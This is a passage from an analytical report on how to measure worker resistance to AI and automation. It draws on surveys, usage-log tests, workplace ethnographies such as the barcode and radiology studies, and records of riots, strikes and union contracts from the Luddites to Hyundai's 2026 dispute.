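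| | Average angst of 4 or more out of 5 | Average angst of 2 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their job assisted by AI | 65% | 42% |
| Resistance to adopting AI at work, out of 5 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

All of these figures are self-reported. The firms draw conclusions about usage metrics but did not check anyone's answers against usage logs. They interpret the result as a sign that fear drives people to use AI without real commitment, which would explain why licences appear heavily used while results disappoint.

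Other explanations also fit. Common method variance could produce the link between anxiety and resistance. Anxious people may overstate their AI use for the same reason that they are anxious. Industry could matter too, because technology and finance had the highest anxiety and also use AI heavily. The reported levels of AI use are also hard to believe. Even the calm group said that AI assisted with 42% of their job, when Gallup found that about one in eight American employees used AI daily.

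The result also seems at odds with Anthropic's survey, in which the people who delegated most to Claude were the most hopeful. The two surveys asked about different things, and Anthropic's respondents had chosen to open a personal account, whereas many of Ferrazzi Greenlight's may have been using what their employer gave them. If that is the reason, heavy users tend to be enthusiastic when they chose the tool but may resent it when they didn't. Nobody can confirm this without linking the anxiety answers to workplace logs. Until then, planners should take the finding as a reason not to assume that heavy users welcome the tool, and should not use the 65% or the 4.6 in a forecast.

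### Testing whether logged use reflects acceptance

To tell accepted use from token compliance, it is more useful to look at whether people keep what the tool produces and go on using it when nobody is checking than to rely on any usage count.

The first can be tested by taking a random sample of work sessions, with consent, and checking a month later whether the output is in the finished work. For code this means lines still in the product, and for text, passages that survived editing. If the output of 60 out of 100 sessions is kept, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Amazon has moved part of the way towards this with a measure it calls normalised deployments, which Tilo describes as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, rather than counting tokens.

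The test doesn't suit every kind of use. In Anthropic's June data, about a third of Claude conversations produced written documents and a sixth produced code or other technical work, but another third produced explanations, guidance and similar help, which may be useful without leaving a trace in a file. For those, researchers have to rely on a short follow-up question to the user. Kept output is also weak evidence where staff are required to use AI, since a worker who has stopped caring may pass on whatever it wrote.

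The second test requires removing the target and the individual reports for a randomly chosen half of the teams and keeping them for the rest. If work-related use falls from 30 to 21 sessions per person in the teams without them and stays at 30 in the others, about 30% of the logged use depended on pressure. The Chinese firm's branches came close to this design when they halved the monthly target at different times.

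Measuring use after monitoring has stopped still requires some monitoring. The employer can keep totals for each team and delete the individual records, but staff must believe it has done this, and Amazon's staff did not believe a milder promise about their evaluations. Staff may be more convinced if an outside body holds the records. Measured use may also go up in an office where AI carries a stigma, because ending the reports could bring hidden use into the open.

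| | Use lasts without monitoring | Use falls without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs mostly kept | Staff have accepted the tool | The tool works, but staff need a push, or its usefulness was confined to a few tasks |
| Outputs mostly discarded | Staff are experimenting or learning, or don't believe that monitoring has stopped | Token compliance |

The test should run for at least two months, because in the first weeks people may carry on from habit or caution.

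## Observing workarounds and token compliance on site

Usage records can show that staff discard a tool's output, but not what they do instead. To find that out, somebody has to watch them work. In an organisational ethnography, a researcher spends months inside a workplace, watching the work or taking part in it, interviewing people about what they have just done, and collecting the documents they use.

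*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) shows how much work on-site observation can take. The researchers spent ten months and more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses. They held 33 interviews, 21 of them informal conversations during work or short breaks, and read the technical papers and regulatory filings on the hospital's AI tools. The radiologists also trained students, so they often explained their reasoning aloud, including their doubts.

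An observer on site can notice practices that a questionnaire misses because its author didn't think of them, or that logs miss because they happen outside the software. The observer can also compare these practices with the written procedure and hear a worker explain them one way to a manager and another way to a colleague. Staying for months helps to separate early problems with a new system from settled habits.

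### Output restriction in two factories

Observers documented hidden resistance long before offices had computers. At Western Electric's Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago, researchers watched 14 men in the bank wiring room from November 1931 to May 1932. The men wired, soldered and inspected switching equipment. Although their pay rose with the output of the whole group, they had settled on two finished units as a proper day's work, which was 6,000 to 6,600 connections depending on the type of unit. The company's target was 7,312. The men teased anyone who worked too fast, or punched him on the arm.

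The men told an interviewer that if they produced more, the company would cut the pay rate or lay somebody off, although none of them had seen this happen. They also reported steadier output than the observer counted, leaving some of a good day's work unreported so they could claim it on a slow day. The men had therefore partly made up the department's production records, which looked like a direct measure of behaviour. The pattern lasted until the Depression left the room without enough work and the study ended.

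The American sociologist Donald Roy ran a drill in the machine shop of a steel-processing plant for about ten months in 1944 and 1945, without telling the managers or the other workers that he was doing research. Operators earned a set price per piece, with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour. On well-priced jobs they stopped at about $1.25 an hour, because they expected management to retime the job and cut the price if anyone turned in more. On badly priced jobs they saw no chance of earning much above the minimum, so they settled for it and worked slowly.

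The amount of production lost to the ceiling depended on the job. On a job that could pay $2 an hour at full speed, an operator would earn the accepted $10 for an eight-hour shift in five hours and could idle for the other three, or 37.5% of the shift. Roy found that the group was restricting production "day in and day out", in several ways at once. His colleagues explained the ceiling to him, sometimes angrily, when he seemed likely to break it, but they had no reason to explain it to the people who set the prices.

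Workers with an AI tool can face the same choice, although neither of these groups was resisting a new machine. Someone who can now write a weekly report in two hours instead of four may expect to be given a second report if they say so. That person would probably claim only a modest time saving in a survey and hand in the report at the usual time.

### Computer systems that staff avoided, then adapted

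In the early 1980s the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied workplaces that were introducing computers, including paper mills. Mill operators who had judged the pulp by touch and smell now had to run the process from screens in a control room, and some told her they felt cut off from it. At first many didn't trust the readings and went out to check the equipment themselves. In one mill, operators repeatedly forced open the automatic doors meant to keep fumes out of the control room, until the doors no longer closed properly. A questionnaire about computers would probably not have covered this behavior.

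Wanda Orlikowski's 1992 study examined the first months of a large consulting firm's rollout of Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and discussions. Senior management expected consultants to use it to pool their expertise. Most used it for email or as a private filing cabinet, if they used it at all, and some could not say what it was for. They had received little training and could not bill clients for the hours they spent learning it. They also competed with one another for promotion, so they could lose an advantage by sharing what they knew. A count of logins would have recorded these consultants as users, though hardly any used the program as the firm had intended. Orlikowski observed only the beginning of the rollout, so we can't tell from her study how long this lasted.

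In *Enacting Integrated Information Technology* (2005), Marie-Claude Boudreau and Daniel Robey studied a large government agency after it had installed an enterprise resource planning system, which runs functions such as finance and purchasing through shared software. Staff first avoided the system as much as they could, then used it but worked around its constraints in ways its designers had not intended. The change came from what Boudreau and Robey call improvised learning, prompted by project leaders, colleagues and "power users", the people who knew the system best. In a 2003 seminar on the study, Robey described the later use as "less perfunctory".

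At this agency, workarounds appeared as staff became more involved with the system. An observer who counted only workarounds would have reported rising resistance just as staff were moving from avoiding the system to using it. A count of workarounds is hard to interpret without knowing what the same people were doing a few months earlier.

### Official and actual practice in newsrooms and courts

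Sociologists call a lasting gap between an organisation's official procedures and its daily work decoupling. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt procedures because outsiders expect them, and then keep them from interfering with the work. A decoupled technology can survive for years because installing it is enough to satisfy those outsiders.

The sociologist Angèle Christin found decoupling in both journalism and criminal justice. She observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, and from 2015 gathered material on four criminal courts in the United States and France. The newsrooms had software that showed how many people were reading each article, and the courts had risk-assessment tools, which use a defendant's record and other details to estimate how likely that person is to reoffend or miss a hearing. According to Stanford News'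 *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), managers in both fields liked to describe their organisations as "data-driven", but many writers, judges and prosecutors did not use the tools.

Christin's paper names three ways in which staff kept the algorithms at a distance:

- Foot-dragging means ignoring the tool or putting off using it. One writer with access to the traffic figures said, "I don't go there and obsessively look at the stats."
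- Gaming means using the tool in a way that produces the result one wants, for example by adjusting the information entered into a risk score.
- Open criticism means attacking the tool's quality or fairness. A former prosecutor called the data behind the scores "controversial".

A survey should pick up open criticism, and foot-dragging should show up in a log as low use. Gaming looks like normal use in a log, and few people will admit to it in a questionnaire, so researchers on site have the best chance of finding it. A later paper by Brayne and Christin on police and courts also reports foot-dragging, along with "data obfuscation", or making records harder to interpret. Staff resented the algorithms because they feared losing skills and being supervised more closely by managers. Brayne and Christin conclude that the technology moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation rather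 than removing it.

Judges can also cite a score without letting it guide them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in pretrial hearings invoked risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased the pressures of heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. Counting the hearings in which a judge cited the score would make judges appear to follow it, because the count would include hearings where the score didn't change the decision and the judge mentioned it only because it agreed.

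Sometimes, though, interviews are enough to reveal resistance. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new tool for predicting reoffending at sentencing. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool and said so, calling it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". They had little to lose by being frank because they were free to ignore it. Workers who could lose their jobs for ignoring a tool have more reason to pretend they use it.

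### Sales staff who only appeared to adopt analytics

Stella Pachidi and three colleagues observed token compliance over two years at a large telecoms company. The firm's 100 account managers sold to other businesses, and knew their customers from frequent lunches, sporting events and years of conversation. The company then introduced algorithms that used historical data to predict what each customer might buy. The account managers said they used the predictions but sold much as before, a response that Pachidi and colleagues call "symbolic conformity" in *Make way for the algorithms*.

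According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), the data scientists who had built the system knew that the account managers were barely using it, but they hid this and declared the new approach a great success. The account managers also reported that they were using the system, so senior managers heard nothing to contradict either group. Senior managers then introduced the system in full, and the account managers eventually lost their jobs.

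The project went ahead in full, although anyone who had measured real use halfway through the two years would have found strong resistance and might reasonably have predicted failure. Token compliance delays the use of a technology in daily work, but it can speed up the decision to adopt it, because managers base that decision on reports. Forecasts therefore need to estimate separately how much staff will use a system and whether management will keep it.

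Pachidi and colleagues studied one company, and nobody can know whether the account managers would have kept their jobs by objecting openly. Still, the case gives good reason to ask who writes the usage reports for an automation project, and what that person would lose if use were low.

### Radiologists who all clicked

At the teaching hospital, Lebovitz and colleagues found a gap between viewing AI results and considering them, with no pretence involved. Three departments used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and assess bone age. Radiologists had to make an independent judgement before clicking to see the AI's result, and all of them clicked. Attitudes to adopting AI were similar across the departments, senior and junior staff used the tools in similar ways, and all three tools had high published accuracy but gave no explanation for their results. Yet only the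 lung specialists regularly took the results into account. Radiologists in the other two departments either ignored them or accepted them without much reflection.

The lung specialists checked their tool's results rather than simply trusting them. In most of the cases the researchers observed, the tool disagreed with the radiologist, usually by marking spots the radiologist had not considered suspicious. The specialists then went back to the scan, zoomed in on the marked area, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and compared older scans. One of them found three unexpected marks, added two to the diagnosis and rejected the third. These checks took extra time in a department already under pressure to work quickly, but the specialists thought them worthwhile.

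A general attitude survey and a count of clicks would both have rated the three departments as equal. A question about the specific tool might have done better, in line with the matching principle, since the lung specialists praised theirs warmly and one called it "mission-critical". But they had been checking its results for some time by then, so a survey taken before the rollout could not have relied on that praise. The chest department had owned its tool for several years, which suggests its way of working was a settled habit. The researchers do not describe the other departments as moving towards the same habit during the ten months.

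### Barcodes on doorjambs

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) is the best example of a study that combines observation with system logs. It covered five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. In barcode systems, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug packet, and a computer checks both against the prescription. If something doesn't match, the nurse gets an alert and must either correct the problem or override the alert and give a reason. At two of the hospitals, the researchers carried out 62 structured observations and shadowed 31 nurses. They also interviewed 29 nurses and several managers and pharmacists, sat in on staff meetings, took part in one hospital's formal review of how its medication process could fail, and read a month of override logs from four hospitals.

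The researchers identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Nurses skipped steps, such as scanning the patient's wristband, or did them in the wrong order, such as recording a dose before the patient had swallowed it. They also added steps. Some staff stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, supply cupboards and clipboards, or wore several on their sleeves, and scanned those instead of the wristbands.

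Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the 307,698 medication administrations logged in December 2005. They overrode the separate check of the patient's identity in 4.2% of cases (6,035 of 142,203). Neither rate measures how common workarounds are, because when a nurse scans a copy of the wristband on a doorjamb, the log records a correct scan of the right patient, even if the nurse then walks into the wrong room. The paper lists which sources documented each type of workaround, and a count of them shows that the logs alone would have revealed little.

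| Source | Types of workaround documented, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Observation and shadowing | 13 |
| Formal review of possible failures | 13 |
| Staff meetings | 10 |
| Interviews | 6 |
| Override logs | 3 |

These counts partly reflect how much effort went into each method. The logs also supplied what the observers could not, the reasons for tens of thousands of overrides, including rare ones such as a patient too agitated to scan. Koppel and colleagues used these reasons to decide what to watch and ask about next. The observers in turn explained entries that were too vague to act on. In about 24,600 of the 31,772 medication overrides, the nurse had reported only that the barcode would not scan. On the wards, the researchers found barcodes that were torn, soaked or crinkled, and some that were covered by another label reminding staff to scan the barcode.

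None of the workarounds was malicious, and the nurses did not reject the system. Over a later twelve-month period, the four hospitals logged 23,828 alerts after which staff apparently changed what they were doing, for instance by fetching the right drug. Hospital committees routinely discussed the workarounds, so a manager could have learned about many of them by attending those meetings.

Later researchers measured how often workarounds occurred. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), trained students accompanied 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew they were being watched, but not exactly what the observer was recording. Of 5,793 medication administrations, 62.7% involved at least one workaround, most commonly a procedural one such as not scanning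 at all.

Comparing this 62.7% with the 10.3% override rate can't provide a correction factor for the workarounds that logs miss. The two figures come from different countries and systems about ten years apart, and a single administration could involve a workaround without any reason to override an alert. The comparison does fit the finding that logs miss most types of workaround.

The Dutch hospitals had used their systems for two to eight years, so these were not problems of the first few weeks. Nurses with more than two years' experience did not differ significantly from newer ones, but the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high where each nurse had six or more patients as where each had five or fewer. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if half of administrations involved a workaround on the better-staffed wards, about 85% would on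 the others. The odds were also 3.6 times as high on the evening round as on the early morning one.

*Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), a Patient Safety Solutions newsletter, reports similar results from Norway, where Mulac and colleagues saw nurses depart from the barcode policy in more than half of their observations. Its author also recalls the first nurse he watched when his own hospital introduced barcodes. The label on the drug was smudged, so the nurse bypassed the check by copying a label from the prescribing system.

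### Generative AI

Most evidence on generative AI at work still comes from surveys, interviews and logs, but researchers have begun to spend time on site. In February 2026 Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye described an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed the company two days a week and held more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Employees adopted them readily, and many felt more productive. Employees also took on work that had belonged to other people, and kept prompting during lunch breaks and in the evenings.

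This gap differs from the others because nobody at the company was resisting. Staff had expected AI to save them time. They finished individual tasks faster but worked as much as before or more. Ranganathan and Ye warn that this can lead to fatigue and poorer work. Heavy early use could therefore precede a decline that a forecast based on the first few months would miss. Like most ethnographies, the study covers only one company, in this case a technology firm.

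Workers may also not know they are dealing with AI, a problem that interviews alone can reveal. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 Indian gig workers in driving, delivery and home services, and 21 other people connected with the industry. Algorithms allocate the jobs and assess the workers, but the workers believed people at the company made these decisions. They were partly right, since people set the rules. Most did not know the term "AI", though they described its effects on their pay and penalties in detail.

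If a survey asked these workers how they feel about AI, they would answer about something else or not at all. Their app usage would be equally misleading. Chat support was the most-used feature, but workers complained that it could not resolve penalties or blocked accounts, and they wanted to speak to a person. Kumar and Narayanan did not accompany workers on their rounds, so the study provides much more evidence of what workers believe than of how they get around the app.

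### What on-site studies can't tell a forecaster

An ethnography usually covers one organisation or a handful. It can show that a form of resistance exists and how it works, but not how common it is elsewhere. Published cases probably exaggerate the gap between official and actual practice, because a study in which staff used the software as intended would attract little interest.

Managers decide who may observe a workplace, and a company hiding a failed project is unlikely to invite an observer. Managers may also choose which team the observer sees. Roy avoided both problems by concealing his purpose, but a researcher today would have trouble getting ethics approval for a covert study, and an employer who tried one would lose the staff's trust.

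People also behave differently when somebody is watching. Koppel and colleagues expected nurses to follow the rules more closely under observation, which would mean the observers saw too few workarounds. With AI, observation could instead exaggerate resistance. The freelancers in Almog's experiment used AI less when an evaluator could see it, so an observer in an office that disapproves of AI might record less use than usual. Observers can also miss a workaround so common that everyone takes it for the official procedure.

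Finally, this kind of research is slow. The radiology fieldwork took place in 2019, and the findings were published in 2022. The delay mattered little because American regulators did not allow the approved tools to change while in use. But an employer's AI assistant may change several times during a ten-month study, and a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

### A two-week observation plan

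Someone estimating resistance to a project rarely has ten months for observation. Two weeks are enough to find the main workarounds and learn whether the log captures them, if the observers concentrate on one system and a few kinds of task. The plan below uses methods from the hospital studies and is designed for two observers.

1. Days 1 and 2: prepare. Write down the official procedure step by step, and read the log for the past month, including any reasons that staff gave for overrides. Then ask four or five experienced users to go through the steps and say where each could go wrong. In the barcode study, a longer review of this kind documented as many types of workaround as observation did.
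2. Day 3: practise. Both observers watch the same ten tasks, fill in the same form separately and compare results. If they disagree about what counts as a workaround, they should tighten the definition before going on.
3. Days 4 to 8: watch. Draw the people at random from a staff list, so that the manager doesn't choose them, and include the busiest hours and the latest shift. Record every step that someone skips, reorders or adds, and any other tool that appears, such as a phone or a private spreadsheet. Ask about it straight after the task: "What would have happened if you had done it the official way?"
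4. Day 9: interview. Show the list of workarounds, without names, to people the observers did not watch. Ask when someone would need each one, which is easier to answer than whether they do it themselves.
5. Day 10: compare with the log. Look up each observed task and note how it appears there.

The last step is worth keeping even if time runs short. Suppose the observers saw workarounds in 60 tasks, and the log shows 45 of those tasks as normal use. Anyone relying on the log would miss the workarounds in three-quarters of these tasks, and the observers can list which ones. That share applies only to this system and these tasks, but it is much better than a guess.

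When the system is an AI assistant, observers should watch for work done outside the tool. Someone may finish a document by hand and then submit a few prompts, paste confidential text into a chatbot on a phone, or generate a draft and retype most of it.

Two weeks of observation can also give a rough estimate of how often workarounds occur. If observers see a workaround in 40% of 160 tasks, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points if the tasks were independent. The actual margin is wider because one person tends to do the job the same way each time. If the observers watch 20 people do eight tasks each, and the correlation between one person's tasks is moderate (.3), the margin is about 13 points. Watching 40 people do four tasks each reduces it to about 10 or 11 points. Watching more people for a shorter time is therefore better, although a short visit may not give them time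 to relax around the observer.

Such a study will mostly miss rare behaviour. Even if the 160 tasks were independent and none of them involved a certain workaround, that workaround could still occur in almost 2% of tasks overall.

Staff should know from the start who the observers are, what they are recording, and that no manager will see names. As in the Dutch study, the observers can say broadly that they are studying how people do a particular job, without announcing that they are counting workarounds. They need to agree beforehand on when they will step in. The Dutch observers had instructions to intervene if they saw a potentially dangerous error, and to keep the observation in the data.

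## Recording sabotage and organised refusal

Two weeks of observation will usually miss a strike or a once-a-year act of sabotage, but court files, newspapers and signed contracts may record them. These records show what some workers did and sometimes what it cost, but they reveal little about how many others disliked the technology and did nothing.

### Machine-breaking in England

The Luddites were English textile workers who destroyed machinery in organised raids between 1811 and 1816, starting in Nottingham. They objected to certain machines because of their effects on pay, working conditions and the quality of the cloth, though people now use the name for anyone who dislikes technology. Mill owners shot at them, and the authorities ended the movement with soldiers, executions and transportation to penal colonies.

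A larger wave of unrest, the Captain Swing riots, began in Kent in August 1830. It included more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities across 45 counties. The machines rioters mainly targeted were threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

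Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They located machines using advertisements in 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers and official farming surveys, then matched them to court and newspaper records of riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with at least one.

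That comparison doesn't prove that the machines caused the riots, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to estimate the machines' effect. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and before 1830 soil type had no link to unrest. Riots could not have changed the soil, so any difference in rioting between the two kinds of parish was probably due to the machines. By this method, each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots between 1830 and 1832, compared with less than 0.4 in the simple comparison.

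The finding that machines caused riots is more secure than the estimate of 6.4 riots per machine. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, which at that rate would have caused about 0.4 riots, more than the actual average of 0.31. The newspapers also missed most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had appeared in the advertisements. Each recorded machine therefore probably stands for several real ones, so the effect of a single machine was probably much smaller than the estimate.

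For a forecast, it matters more whether the riots delayed the machines, and there is little evidence on that. A 2017 working-paper version of the study, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas affected by the riots. The 2020 article does not repeat the claim. Even if it is right, farmers in those areas may have held back for another reason, such as cheap labour that made machines less worthwhile.

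Fear of protest may also have slowed adoption before anyone rioted. Caprettini and Voth cite an Oxfordshire farmer who was pressed to take on so many labourers that he had them dig with spades instead of using a plough. This kind of resistance leaves no record of conflict because the machines were never bought.

### The dockworkers' strike and contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts, had declared that it would not accept automation or semi-automation in any port operation, according to The Maritime Executive. In October 2024 its members stopped work for three days. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes this as their first coastwide strike since 1977. They returned to work after winning a 62% pay rise over six years, with automation still unresolved. The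 union and employers settled that issue in January 2025, shortly before the deadline for a second strike.

Nearly 99% of members then approved the contract, as Schuler (2025), in *Done Deal*, reported. It allows a good deal of what the union had said it would refuse. USMX's *Master Contract*, the text agreed with the employers' group United States Maritime Alliance, sets these rules until 30 September 2030:

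| Technology | May employers use it? |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals or container-handling equipment, "devoid of human interaction" | No |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | No |
| New rail-mounted or rubber-tired cranes that stack containers | Yes, and remotely, if a union operator controls the vertical and horizontal movement. There must be at least one operator per machine while it serves ships and trucks at the same time |
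| Rail-mounted stacking cranes already in use | Yes, with their current staffing |
| Other new technology | Yes, once the two sides agree on staffing or an arbitrator rules |
| Minor technology that doesn't affect jobs or hours | Yes, without the full procedure, if both sides' committee chairs agree |

The union's summary, reported in FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*, adds that automation and AI may not perform clerical work.

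The union cannot veto new technology outside the two bans, but it can delay it and impose conditions. The employer notifies the union, and local negotiators have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to resolve the dispute. If the committee also fails, the case must go to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator has 30 days after the hearing to rule. If every stage runs to its limit, the procedure takes 210 days plus the hearing. Employers must finish it before they buy the equipment and repeat it at every terminal. An operator that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day.

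Cello Square's *ILA targets rail-mounted gantry cranes amid impasse in port labor talks* reports that the union had failed under three contracts to block semi-automated cranes, which the Port of Virginia had used since 2007 and the Port of New York and New Jersey since 2014. Labor Notes reported in January 2025 that Virginia planned to add 36 to its existing 116. It also reported, before the contract was public, that employers would add jobs at cranes already in place, but the signed contract leaves staffing at those cranes unchanged.

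A forecaster who took the union's declaration literally would have wrongly expected no more of these cranes. But the opposition did have an effect, since the only fully autonomous cranes in American ports are on the West Coast, where a different union represents the dockworkers. According to PMA (2025), the West Coast employers' association, that union agreed in its contract to let employers automate terminals from 2008 in return for substantial benefits. On both coasts, employers paid for the right to use new machines. In the East, the top hourly wage will rise from $39 to $63 (Fortune, 2025), although part of that rise would probably have come without any dispute over automation.

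### Hollywood writers

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its first contract terms on AI after a strike in 2023. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* notes that studios must tell writers when material they hand over was made with AI. Studios also can't require a writer to use AI, though a writer may choose to with the company's consent. The terms protect writers' control over their own use of AI but don't stop a studio from using it elsewhere.

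In 2026 the two sides reached a new agreement within weeks of starting talks, without a strike (Fortune, 2026). According to WGA's summary, it keeps the 2023 protections and adds one requirement, that companies notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. The clause does not forbid such licences or guarantee writers any of the money. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90% (WGA, 2026).

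That vote is weak evidence of what writers think about AI. The main issue in the talks was the union's health fund, and each member could only accept or reject the whole package. The dockworkers' 99% vote is weak evidence for a similar reason, because it covered a 62% pay rise along with the rules on cranes.

### Hyundai and the robots

The most costly automation dispute of 2026 may have been at Hyundai Motor in South Korea. In June its workers voted by 92% to authorise a strike and demanded a veto over robots in its factories (Stan, 2026, *Hyundai robot strike*). The dispute concerned Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, described the threatened strike as a way to secure job protections.

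The strikes began in July and lasted 60 hours in total, including the union's first full-day walkout in ten years. Industry sources quoted in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) put the losses at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) puts them at more than 1 trillion won. The higher figure is about 42 million won, or $30,000, per vehicle, a believable price for a car. The lower figure is about $13,000 per vehicle for the same number of vehicles, so it is probably too low or counts fewer vehicles.

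Resistance to robots does not account for all of this cost. *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a news item on the Russian site iXBT, reports Hyundai's statement in July that the strikers' demands concerned pay and working conditions, and that the first robots would arrive at an American plant in 2028. Hyundai had an interest in playing down the robots, and the union in using them to gain support. Lee's August report lists new technology among the main issues that delayed a deal.

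Under the August agreement, Hyundai will tell the union about new technology projects as they progress, respond to changes in the industry jointly with employees, and create 500 technical jobs at its Korean plants over two years. Neither report mentions a veto. The World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), which is hostile to the union's leaders, confirms that the agreement took effect. The strike vote predicted the strike well because it concerned a specific act in the near future, but it was a poor guide to how far workers would hold out over robots.

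Other disputes also combined AI with ordinary demands. *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) shows a New York Times Guild rally in May where members called for AI protections along with health care, hybrid working and higher pay. We can't calculate a rate of organised refusal from prominent disputes like these, because workplaces where a union settled the issue of automation quietly, or never raised it, go unreported.

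### Individual sabotage

The public record contains very little about individual workers sabotaging AI, and no widely known case from 2025 or 2026 in which a court, an employer or an investigator confirmed that a worker had damaged an AI system to resist it. The closest example is at Amazon, where staff padded their usage scores by overusing the tool rather than avoiding it.

If the surveys are right, such cases should be common. Even the one-in-ten figure for deliberate opposition, a much stricter measure than Writer's headline 29%, would mean 1,000 people in a company with 10,000 AI users.

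Much of this gap comes from Writer's loose definition of sabotage, which includes refusing training. A manager would deal with that in a conversation or an appraisal, and it would never reach a court. The survey also relies on people to describe their own motives, and someone who hands in poor AI output may have been careless rather than hostile.

The public record, by contrast, misses acts that did happen. Poor output that a worker produced on purpose looks the same as an AI tool's ordinary mistakes, and nobody investigates until someone suspects intent. An employer that finds a culprit has good reason to settle privately, because customers would learn from a trial that its systems were vulnerable. If a case reaches court, it will probably be filed as computer damage or breach of contract, so a search for "AI sabotage" may not find it. Even a conviction would not establish the motive, because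 people also damage systems over personal grievances or for money.

An employer can estimate sabotage better from its own incident records. Suppose a company logs 40 serious faults in an automated system in a year. Investigators trace 30 to software or honest mistakes and two to deliberate acts, and can't explain the other eight. Deliberate acts then caused between two and ten of the faults, or 5% to 25%. The range is wide, but it is based on real damage to one system. It leaves out acts that did too little damage for anyone to log.

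### Why a lack of protest is not consent

Open conflict may be more likely where workers can't avoid a technology quietly. An office worker who dislikes an AI assistant can leave it unopened, or enter a few prompts and do the job by hand. A farm labourer in 1830 could not avoid a threshing machine, because the farmer ran it and it replaced the labourer's winter work. A dockworker can't ignore a crane that no longer needs an operator. People in these positions can accept the change, leave, or fight it.

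The Swing riots offer some indirect support. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres, where a labourer might find other work. In the nearer half, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. They explain this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", leaving a bad situation, and "voice", protesting against it. They call the result suggestive because it comes from the simple comparison, not the soil method. Applying it to offices is also an analogy, since leaving for a town is different from staying in a job and quietly avoiding a tool.

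Workers who lose one way of avoiding a technology may find another instead of openly resisting. When the Chinese medical-device firm made its AI assistant compulsory, employees could no longer ignore it, so many padded their query counts. Open conflict is more likely when workers can neither fake compliance nor leave.

Even then, workers need the means to protest. Swing riots were more common in densely populated parishes, where it was easier to gather a crowd, and the authorities responded with troops and 252 death sentences. Dockworkers have unusual power because a short strike can halt a country's container trade. Employees without a union may have stronger feelings but no way to act on them together. Contracts can also forbid protest. The dockworkers' agreement has a no-strike clause, with an exception when an operator breaks the automation rules and refuses to admit it. A lack of strikes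 before September 2030 would therefore be weak evidence of what dockworkers think of the cranes.

Before assuming that workers accept a new system because they haven't openly resisted it, a planner should find out whether they could avoid using it unnoticed. If they could, resistance will appear as low or token use, and a forecast should allow for it even if nobody has complained. If they could not, the planner should look at the union's demands, when its contract expires and how much a stoppage would cost. Without a union, resignations may be the only visible sign of resistance.

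## Separating unwillingness from poor tools, lack of access and lack of reward

A worker may avoid a system because they dislike it, find it useless, cannot open it, or lose money by using it. Low usage figures do not distinguish between these reasons, but the remedies differ. Neither training nor a better interface will help a worker who has no licence or whose pay falls with every use.

Researchers who study management information systems, the software that gives managers data about their organisation, have long offered three explanations of resistance. Each implies different predictions and a different remedy.

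| Where the cause lies | What it predicts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The people | The same individuals would resist in another post or with another system | Train, persuade or replace them |
| The system | Resistance ends once the faults are fixed | Repair or redesign it |
| The fit between the system and who holds power | People who lose by the system resist it and people who gain accept it, even if it works well | Change what they lose |

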